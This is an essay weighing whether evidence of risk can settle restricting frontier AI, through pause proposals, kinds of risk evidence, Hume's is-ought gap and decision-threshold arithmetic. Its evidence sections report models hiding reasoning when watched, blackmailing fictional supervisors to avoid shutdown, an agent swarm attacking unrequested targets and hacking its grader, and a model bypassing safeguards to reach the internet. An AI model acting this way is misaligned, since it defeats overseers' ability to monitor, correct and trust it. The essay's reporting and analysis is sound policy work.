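# Can evidence of risk settle whether to restrict frontier AI development?

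## The dispute, the evidence and three meanings of "settle"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, do most of that work. They train a model for months on a very large number of specialised chips, then run the finished model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. By December, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI, frontier models were solving complex problems on their own and writing their own internal code, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

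People disagree about whether governments should restrict frontier AI development. A restriction is any rule that stops, delays or caps that development, whether for two months or permanently. Much of the argument is about risk evidence, which means observations, test results, incident reports and forecasts that bear on how likely and how severe harm from frontier AI is. The harder question is whether such evidence could ever decide the matter alone, or whether the case for restriction also needs a value premise, meaning a premise about what is good, acceptable, owed or permitted.

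### The proposals, from mild to severe

The mildest of the prominent proposals is a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One would require a company with a markedly more capable new model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期*, 2026). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027, a step that Amodei described as proactive and not a response to any incident (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*,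 2026).

Amodei would also let public authorities block a model's release, training and use inside the company if it posed risks that society could not accept, or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of capability. Someone would have to decide which risks society could not accept. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) should become relative to people, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

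A training pause goes further. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite one at the DealBook Summit in New York in November. According to Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*, he would stop the biggest training runs, exempt narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, and let the companies keep selling inference while they made their existing models more secure. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked those for years. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argued that the new Congress should take it up in 2027. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than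 GPT-4.

Krueger, Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday belong to a team that has worked out how governments might maintain a pause for about ten years. Under their "hardwired" pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Governments would find and register the training-capable chips already in use, check that nobody was training models on them, and phase them out. The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain, in which a single Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips. It also assumes that the United States and China would both want a pause if each could verify that the other was keeping to it. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness may be the hardest part.

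The most severe proposal is prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe, has worked on a treaty to pause AI development and stop superintelligence. Its researcher Aaron Scher presented the idea in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Associated Press reports that the ban would be permanent.

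### Who stands where

Some people in the dispute are neither clearly for nor clearly against restriction. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and one of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. His comment appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a collection by the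 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), which also includes an early tally that put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter is therefore good evidence about the field's leadership but weaker evidence about its workforce.

The Trump administration opposes binding limits. According to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, President Trump has stressed winning the race with China, signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and chosen a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. But the administration has intervened over particular products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order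 did not restrict the models' development.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks warnings of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and the biggest danger is centralised control of AI. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who sat on the panel with Hendrycks, objected that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Despite his five principles, Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

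### Four kinds of risk evidence

Laboratory tests let researchers choose the conditions and repeat them. In her comment on the July letter, Dawn Song of Meta cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, evaluations in which frontier agents found and exploited real-world software vulnerabilities. A test of ability supports its conclusion fairly directly, because an agent that breaks into a program during the test has shown that it can. Researchers must still infer how much damage somebody could do with that ability against live defences.

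Tests of how a model is disposed to behave are much harder to interpret. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers had to infer from its behaviour under those conditions what it would do elsewhere. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is equally consistent with its being safe or unsafe. Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. TVW mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, and a sceptic can fairly ask whether the fictional setting produced the behaviour.

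Incidents avoid that problem, since they happen outside any simulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei infers from these observations that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment (roughly, aims that its developers did not intend) could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. That inference holds only if capabilities keep growing at something like the recent rate and developers fail to reduce the misalignment in the meantime, and the break-in alone doesn't establish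 either condition.

There were other incidents that year. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe ones across the industry, including at Anthropic, and in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Sometimes people can only infer the cause of an incident. When air traffic control, banking and other networks failed in November, many people feared AI-powered attacks, but Holliday said only that AI was known to have caused some recent cyberattacks and that people were wondering about the rest.

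Surveys of experts measure opinion. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the organisation AI Impacts saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", which is an advocate's paraphrase. Using such a figure to measure the actual danger assumes that the respondents are good judges of an unprecedented event, though nobody has a track record of predicting one like it. Estimates of different outcomes are also easy to confuse. Amodei's well-known estimate of 1 in 4 is for AI's future going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Some researchers distrust AI companies' warnings altogether. Scientific American noted that sceptics can read them as business strategy, and quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement.

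The last kind is theoretical argument. Altman and Brockman argue that even if developers align an AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This argument contains no observations, so its conclusion is only as good as its premises about understanding and control, and the word "may" leaves the probability open. But the most severe proposals target systems that nobody has built, and applying evidence from tests or incidents to those systems requires some theory about how present models resemble future ones. Researchers can check parts of such a theory, for example by measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research, but they cannot check all of it before the systems exist.

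### Three senses of "settle"

Evidence can settle a question by justifying a conclusion, so that anyone who weighs the evidence correctly ought to accept it. It can also settle a question by bringing informed people to agree. Or it can end a political conflict, so that the losing side stops fighting the decision even if it isn't persuaded.

Suppose a family is arguing about whether the grandfather, who is 84, should still drive. An optician tests his eyes and finds that he cannot read a number plate at the legal distance. Combined with the premise that people who cannot see the road should not drive, which nobody in the family disputes, the test result justifies taking away his keys. His children all accept this, but he thinks the optician's chart was badly lit and keeps driving. The evidence has justified a conclusion without convincing the whole family or ending the quarrel. The family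 could also agree without good evidence. A dent in the car might frighten them all, grandfather included, into agreeing that he should stop, even though a delivery van made the dent while he was asleep. Or his insurance premium could double and lead him to sell the car, which would end the quarrel without changing anybody's mind about his eyes.

The same gaps exist in the dispute over AI. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among informed people who all thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they still could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. An election might do more than any test result to end the conflict. Krueger reads the midterms of November 2026 as a demand for a pause, and Democrats will control Congress from January. If they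 passed a pause and it held, the political fight could end whether or not the evidence justified the pause.

### The two answers

Those who think that risk evidence is enough can admit that the argument also needs a value premise. They would say that everybody already accepts the premise, which is that nobody may gamble with the survival of civilisation, and that the decision therefore depends on the evidence. Nate Soares of MIRI, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see 90% or more. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he says, it would be closed immediately. The range is his own summary of expert opinion, but the argument holds even if the true figures are a good deal lower, because the optimists' figure alone would be enough to close the bridge. Prominent opponents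 of a pause also seem to dispute the facts more than the values. LeCun thinks that the danger of a takeover is overblown. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. If the disagreement is mainly about facts, better evidence should be able to resolve it.

The opposing answer is that the bridge is a misleading case. Officials readily close a dangerous bridge because drivers can take another road with little inconvenience. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, in which case a long pause would do great harm to people who are ill now. Hodak thinks that restriction would also involve mass surveillance. Two people could agree on every probability and still differ on how many cures to give up for a given reduction in the risk of extinction, or on whether to accept mass surveillance in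 exchange for safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests that Amodei clarify his objection by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he still said no, his reason could not be the fear that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, and his answer would have to rest on the benefits and on his confidence in safe development. Some of the people who have studied restriction most closely also decline to conclude from their findings whether it should happen. Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist, writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, report that a global pause is feasible and likely to be sustainable, but say that whether to have one "is for policymakers to decide".

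## Why findings about risk do not by themselves imply a policy

Both of these answers allow that the case for restriction contains a value premise. They disagree about whether that premise matters in practice. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The risk premise: if frontier AI development continues unrestricted, there is a certain probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.
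2. The effectiveness premise: a particular restriction would reduce that probability by a stated amount, at a stated cost.
3. The value premise: a reduction of that size is worth that cost, and governments ought to make it.

Therefore, governments ought to impose the restriction.

Capability tests, incident reports and expert surveys are mostly evidence about how large the risk is. Even if everybody knew that the risk was exactly 10%, someone who wanted a ten-year pause would still have to show that the pause would lower it. That depends on facts about chip factories, inspectors and the progress of safety research.

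In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long to delay superintelligence, assuming that the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. His model recommends the longest delays when the research is fairly slow. If it is very fast, the risk soon drops without a long wait, and if it is barely moving, waiting achieves little. So two people who agree about today's risk can disagree about a five-year pause because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds. Bostrom also thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, which is a reason to pause later rather than now, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He may be wrong on these points, but evidence that a model can break into a bank would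 not show that he is.

More evidence could fill this gap, and the Berkeley team's work on a hardwired pause is an attempt to supply some. The gap between the facts and the value premise is different because evidence alone cannot fill it.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality would reason in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, then switch without warning from "is" to "ought". He wanted them to explain how they could deduce an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, which means that the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true.

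Hume's law, which says that descriptive premises cannot entail a normative conclusion, is controversial. The logician Gillian Russell lists 19 works that defend some form of it and 15 that reject it, with Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe on both lists. She then proves a version of it in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. She imagines a set of possible worlds, some of which are ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if it can go from true to false when only the choice of ideal worlds changes, which cannot happen to a descriptive sentence. Given true descriptive premises and a normative conclusion, we can therefore change which worlds are ideal so that the conclusion is false while the premises remain true. This shows that the premises do not entail the conclusion.

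The same procedure applies to the AI dispute. Suppose that the risk is 10%, and that a ten-year pause would halve it but delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease by ten years. With these facts fixed, whether governments ought to pause depends on which worlds are ideal. They ought to if nobody in the ideal worlds takes an avoidable chance with human survival, but not if people in those worlds accept that risk to spare ten years' worth of patients.

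### Prior's tea-drinkers

Russell's theorem includes an exception to handle an argument by Prior, a logician from New Zealand. Prior's *The autonomy of ethics* (1960) offered counterexamples to Hume's law that use only elementary logic. Pigden's (2025) review of Russell's book, also titled *Barriers to Entailment*, retells the best known one: tea-drinking is common in England; therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because an "either/or" statement is true whenever either half is true.

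Prior's argument seems to break Hume's law whether or not the "either/or" statement is normative. If it is, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, he can use it as a descriptive premise, add that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Pigden replies that the moral half of the statement does not affect the inference's validity when it first appears, since the inference would be just as valid with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" in its place. Russell replies that the statement is normative but falls under her exception. As long as tea-drinking is common in England, no change of ideals can make the statement false, so it does not prescribe any action. When Prior then denies that tea-drinking is common, his two premises together are already normative, because their truth now depends on what ought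 to happen to New Zealanders.

An advocate of restriction could copy Prior's argument: OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026; therefore, either OpenAI began to release it then or governments ought to halt frontier AI. This argument is valid, but it doesn't help the advocate. To conclude that governments ought to halt frontier AI, the advocate would have to deny that OpenAI released Astra, and the release was the only reason to believe the "either/or" statement. A slightly weaker form of Hume's law still holds: facts alone do not entail a substantive instruction to do one thing rather than another.

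Pigden points out that the law also gives no support to the idea that value claims are not factual, though some of its admirers have wanted it to. This is because Russell derives the law from a general theorem that covers other barriers too, including one between the past and the future. No set of statements about the past and present entails a substantive statement about what will happen, so test results and incident reports don't strictly entail the risk premise. People still treat the past as evidence about the future, and nobody concludes that forecasts are neither true nor false. An advocate of restriction can likewise argue that the value premise she has to supply is true, but citing another incident report is not enough.

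### Promises and duels

An inference can depend on the meanings of words as well as on logic. If Fritz is a bachelor, it follows from the meaning of "bachelor" that he has no wife. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, uses this example to separate two versions of Hume's law. One is that nobody can get from "is" to "ought" by logic alone, and he regards this as proved. The other is that nobody can do it even with the help of definitions, which is much more debatable.

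In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive what someone ought to do from factual premises, using the definition of a promise. In his example, Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." If both speak English, and Jones isn't drugged, joking or acting in a play, he has promised. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so, other things being equal, Jones is under an obligation and therefore ought to pay. Searle says that his only extra premises are empirical facts, facts about English usage and truths by definition.

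*How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, by Thomson and Thomson, objects to the steps in Searle's argument that rely on the phrase "other things being equal". As Pigden explains the objection, the phrase means that nothing cancels Jones's duty to pay five dollars, as a starving relative's greater need for the money might, and this is itself a moral judgement. Searle could answer by moving the phrase into the conclusion, which would then be that Jones ought to pay if nothing cancels the duty. Pigden accepts that this is still a moral conclusion, so he thinks the objection does not defeat Searle's argument.

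He gives more weight to a criticism by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that people can understand promising perfectly well and still reject it. William Godwin understood promising and rejected it in 1793. He argued that if what I promised to do is right, I ought to do it anyway, and if it is wrong, I ought not to do it, so the promise makes no difference.

Pigden compares Searle's promising case to a duel. Lord Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting to introduce popery, and Wellington challenged him. Under the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought. But to conclude that he had a moral duty to do either, one has to add that people ought to obey the rules of duelling, just as Searle has to add that people ought to obey the rules of promising. Searle's defence was that obligations require consent, which Winchelsea never gave. Pigden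 replies that many people throughout history have believed they had duties they never agreed to, for instance to their parents or their king.

Suppose an AI company had promised to stop training if a model passed some test of dangerous ability, and a model then passed it. This is as close as the AI dispute comes to Searle's example, and the promise would make the test result matter more. But the company would say that a rival was about to overtake it, or that the test was faulty. Searle concedes that once somebody offers a reason for breaking a promise, the situation usually calls for an evaluation. Both sides of the AI dispute offer many reasons for their positions, so even if Searle is right about Jones, he gives little help to anyone who wants to decide about frontier AI without making value judgements.

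### "Safe" and "dangerous"

Legislators are more likely to argue from the words "safe" and "dangerous". If a model is dangerous, it seems that somebody ought to act, and "this model is dangerous" sounds like something a laboratory could find out. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) argued that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude, which is a criticism. Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about "cruel". He thought that such words describe and evaluate at once, and that nobody can separate the two.

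Whether calling a model dangerous implies a policy depends on what "dangerous" means. A regulator might define a dangerous model as one with more than a 1% chance of causing a thousand deaths. Researchers could then try to discover whether a model was dangerous, but the definition would leave open whether to ban it. Or the regulator might mean that the model is riskier than anyone should accept. Calling it dangerous would then imply something about what to do, but researchers could not establish that it was dangerous without a view about which risks are acceptable. It is a mistake to show that a model is dangerous in the statistical sense and then act as though this showed its risks were unacceptable.

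The same risk can count as safe or unsafe depending on the benefits of taking it. Surgeons may reasonably call an operation safe if it kills 2% of patients and the disease would have killed nearly all of them, but nobody would call an airline safe if it killed 2% of its passengers. A system can also pass a safety test without being safe. In the tests simulated in Bostrom's paper, a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

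Putnam would probably object that this reply takes for granted that one can separate the statistical part of "dangerous" from the disapproval. Perhaps one can't. But then anyone who calls a model dangerous is already making a value judgement. The value premise is then part of the risk premise, which makes it harder to notice, and people who disagree with it will dispute the description.

### The poisoned glass

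Someone who thinks that risk evidence is enough need not be worried by this. The argument "this glass is poisoned, so don't drink it" leaves out a value premise, roughly that people ought not to poison themselves. Adding the premise would make the argument formally valid, but in practice nobody needs to hear it because everybody already accepts it. On this view, the value premise in the argument for restriction can also go unstated, because everyone agrees that extinction is bad and the real disagreement is all about the facts.

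This is a good objection, and citing Hume does not answer it, because an argument can need a premise that nobody disputes. But a value premise makes no difference to the dispute only if all the parties accept it *at the strength the argument requires*.

The poisoned glass passes this test because I lose nothing by leaving it alone and drinking from the tap. Suppose instead that a hiker is lost in the desert without water and finds a bottle that has a 2% chance of being poisoned. She still thinks poison is bad, but that isn't enough to decide whether she should drink. She has to compare a 2% chance of dying from the bottle with the likelihood of dying of thirst, and most people would drink. If she already had plenty of water and the bottle merely contained something nicer, most people would leave it, even though the chance of poison would still be 2%.

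Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that extinction is bad, but that premise is too weak to support a restriction that gives up something of value. Even if the risk is only 2%, the low end of Soares's range of expert opinion, the argument needs a stronger premise, such as "a 2% chance of extinction is not worth these benefits", which some people reject.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence could be worth developing even if it might kill everyone. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you, rather than to playing Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, from which about 170,000 people die every day. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues for a global ban, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on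 average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97%.

That figure depends partly on unknown facts, above all whether superintelligence would cure ageing, and partly on values. Bostrom counts only people alive today, and his simplest model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this. In a preface to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. The paper shows that someone can agree that extinction would be terrible and still have a coherent reason to accept a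 risk well above 2%, but it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, or even that Bostrom thinks so.

The reason disappears if one changes the values. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work counted all the people who might ever live and found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely. Extinction would destroy that whole future, whereas a delay of some decades would lose only a small part of it. He can therefore recommend haste or patience depending on whose lives he counts, and experiments on AI systems cannot settle that choice.

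Bostrom is not alone in finding that modest risks can look worth taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses an economic model and notes, with some surprise, how easily a risk of a few per cent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity". But Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom also thinks that AI might kill him before he turns 65, so some of his disagreement with Bostrom may be about how large the risk is.

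Disagreement about the value premise can still become irrelevant if a restriction sacrifices little, as Amodei's proposed waiting period might. Bostrom would object to a long delay in most of his scenarios, but he often favours a brief pause before full deployment, so he and the people who want a ban might well agree to wait two or three months for a noticeable reduction in risk. Any remaining disagreement about that proposal would then be factual. A permanent ban needs a much stronger value premise because it would give up the benefits for good.

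Extreme evidence could have the same effect. If everyone were convinced that the risk was 99% and that safety research was getting nowhere, the best choice under Bostrom's model would be never to launch, and people who care about future generations would agree with him. At 2% or 10%, they would disagree with him because their values differ.

### The argument against restriction

Opponents of restriction are in the same position. One common version of their argument also has three premises:

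1. Frontier AI would bring benefits of a certain size, and carries a certain risk.
2. A restriction would delay or forfeit those benefits, and would reduce the risk by only so much.
3. The benefits that it would forfeit are worth more than the safety that it would buy.

Therefore, governments ought not to impose the restriction.

Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases supports the claim about benefits, but it does not show that the cures are worth the risk. Similarly, it may be true that China would build advanced AI first if America stopped, but the argument against stopping also requires a judgment that this would be worse than the danger of carrying on. Bostrom is unusual in stating the values he assumes, partly in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Most opponents of restriction, like its advocates, leave out their value premise because it seems obvious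 to them.

People who argue that "nobody has shown that this is dangerous, so companies may continue" need a value premise too, because "may" is a normative word. In Russell's system, something is permissible if it happens in at least one ideal world, so changing which worlds count as ideal can make "companies may continue" false, just as it can make "companies must stop" false. Anyone who infers permission from missing evidence relies on a rule about what to do when evidence is missing, and other people may prefer a different rule.

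One factual claim, that a pause is impossible, would help the opponents more. Philosophers widely accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes observed in 1964 that if they are right, a normative conclusion seems to follow from a descriptive premise. In this case, "governments cannot stop AI development" would entail "it is not the case that governments ought to stop it". Russell agrees that the inference is valid and places it under her exception. If there is no possible world in which governments stop AI, no ideal world can include their doing so, whatever one's ideals are.

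Opponents could therefore defeat a proposal on the facts alone, but only by proving it strictly impossible, and their objections are usually weaker than that. When Hodak says that enforcing a training ban would take a surveillance state, he implies that a surveillance state could enforce it, so his objection is about the harm of enforcing the ban rather than whether it can be enforced. Even a proof of impossibility would only relieve governments of the duty to stop AI development, and they could still have a duty to slow it down.

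## How evidence and values combine in a decision threshold

Anyone arguing about a restriction that governments could impose has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the restriction's downsides. By putting numbers on both, they can calculate their decision threshold, which is how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the restriction to be worthwhile. People with different values have different thresholds, and new evidence about the risk changes what someone should do only if it moves their estimate of the probability of catastrophe across their threshold.

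### The formula

Let p be the probability that unrestricted development ends in existential catastrophe, and let r be the share of that probability that a restriction would remove. If p is 10% and r is 0.3, the restriction lowers the risk from 10% to 7%. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be and C how much the restriction would cost, in the same units. On average the restriction prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth having when

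p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold, p*:

p* = C / (r × L)

Doctors have used the same method for decades to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the decision depends on the probability of disease and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation. Suppose p is the probability of disease, B is the treatment's benefit to a sick patient, and H is its harm to a healthy one. Treating is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which happens when p is above H / (B + H). If a drug helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should prescribe it to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being sick.

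The only difference with AI is that a restriction does harm C whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The harm of an unnecessary restriction is therefore C, and the net benefit of a necessary one is r × L − C. Putting these into the doctors' formula gives C / (r × L) again.

Evidence comes in degrees, but a doctor has to either treat a patient or not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between the evidence and that choice. The threshold also shows when more evidence can't change the decision. Suppose a patient has a 98% chance of heart disease if an exercise test is abnormal and a 76% chance if it is normal. A doctor who would treat anyone above 50% can skip the test, because either result would lead to treatment.

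### When the factual dispute decides the policy

The table sets L at 100, so that C is the restriction's cost as a percentage of the badness of the catastrophe, and assumes that the restriction removes 30% of the risk. It compares three possible costs with two estimates of p. The estimates, 0.12% and 20%, are the median answers of sceptical and worried forecasters, respectively, in a study of why people disagree about AI risk.

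| Cost (C) | Threshold (p*) | If p is 0.12% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | Restrict | Restrict |
| 1 | 3.3% | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 10 | 33% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

The restriction is worth 0.036 on the sceptics' estimate of p and 6 on the worried group's, so their dispute about p affects whether to restrict only when the cost lies between those two figures. If the cost is 1, the two groups should disagree about the restriction and keep arguing about p. If the cost is 0.01, the sceptics should support the restriction too, even though they think the worried group's estimate is more than 100 times too high. If the cost is 10, the worried group should oppose the restriction despite believing that there is a one in five chance of catastrophe.

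Doing little harm is not enough to make a restriction one that everybody should accept, because it may also remove little risk. The harm from a 60-day wait might be only 0.01, but the wait would probably remove much less than 30% of the risk. If it removed 0.3%, its threshold would be 3.3%, the same as for a restriction that did a hundred times as much harm and removed a hundred times as much of the risk.

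### Which inputs are facts

The probability of catastrophe and the share of it that a restriction would remove are both factual, however hard they are to estimate. The harm from a restriction and the loss from a catastrophe depend on both facts and values. For example, how many people would die because a five-year pause delayed a cancer drug is a factual question, but how bad those deaths are compared with human extinction is a value judgment.

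The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. People can therefore agree on the threshold without agreeing on how bad anything is in absolute terms, but they disagree about the ratio for two well-known reasons.

One is population ethics, which asks how much weight to give people who may never exist. Suppose the loss of 100 counts only people alive now, and the restriction costs 10. Someone who thinks losing future generations would make extinction a hundred times worse should raise L to 10,000, which lowers the threshold from 33% to 0.33%. The worried forecasters should now support the restriction, but the sceptics still shouldn't. If losing future generations makes extinction ten thousand times worse, the threshold is 0.0033% and both groups should support the restriction.

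The other is discounting, or giving outcomes less weight the later they happen. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today, so most of the distant future has almost no effect on the total. No experiment on a model could determine which rate to use.

Restriction can also have a net benefit apart from reducing the risk that p measures. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment or to concentrate power in a few hands may think slowing it down is good in itself. That person has a reason to restrict it even if p is zero.

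### Could a pause make things worse?

The formula assumes that r is positive. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. She said that alignment research had been mostly theory and had achieved very little before researchers had large language models to study, and that a pause would send them back to theory. If only some countries paused, AI development would move to the others, and progress could be dangerously fast once the pause ended. A worldwide pause would prevent that move, but she put the chance that enforcing one would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%.

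Belrose counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so on those figures the best imaginable pause would remove two percentage points of risk and add at least thirty. People who care more about future generations should then oppose the pause more strongly, because a higher L makes a negative r worse.

Belrose's critics mostly disputed the facts. One replied that the plan was to start by monitoring large computing facilities and work towards a treaty, and that nobody was proposing a temporary pause by a few countries. This critic added that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had mostly worked without producing a world dictatorship. Belrose answered that calling a pause a step towards a treaty doesn't mean the treaty will arrive. Others doubted that there was much alignment progress for a pause to interrupt, since training a chatbot to be polite may only teach it to play a nicer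 character.

Some of this argument is out of date. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study, whereas now they would have GPT-6 Astra and be much less likely to go back to pure theory. The Berkeley team's plan to stop making training chips would also limit the stockpile of hardware available when a pause ended, but it would do less to limit better algorithms, which people can develop without new chips.

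Bostrom lists other ways for a pause to go wrong. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. A brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He gives no probabilities for these, so the list is a reason to be unsure about r rather than evidence that r is negative.

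Disagreement about r can matter as much as disagreement about p. With a cost of 1, a restriction that removes 30% of the risk has a threshold of 3.3%. If it removes only 3%, the threshold rises to 33%, and the worried forecasters should stop supporting the restriction even if their estimate of p stays the same.

### Growth against survival

People have tried to estimate the ratio of cost to loss rather than assume a value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

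In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he says is made up. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year, and economists usually value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because the growth is ten times the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the value of a year of life rises from six times a year's consumption towards ten. They should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

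How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On the model's scale, a typical American's life is worth 6 today, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.

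Jones finds that if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people with γ at 1 should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, neither group should start. Whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% should therefore matter a great deal to someone with γ at 1.

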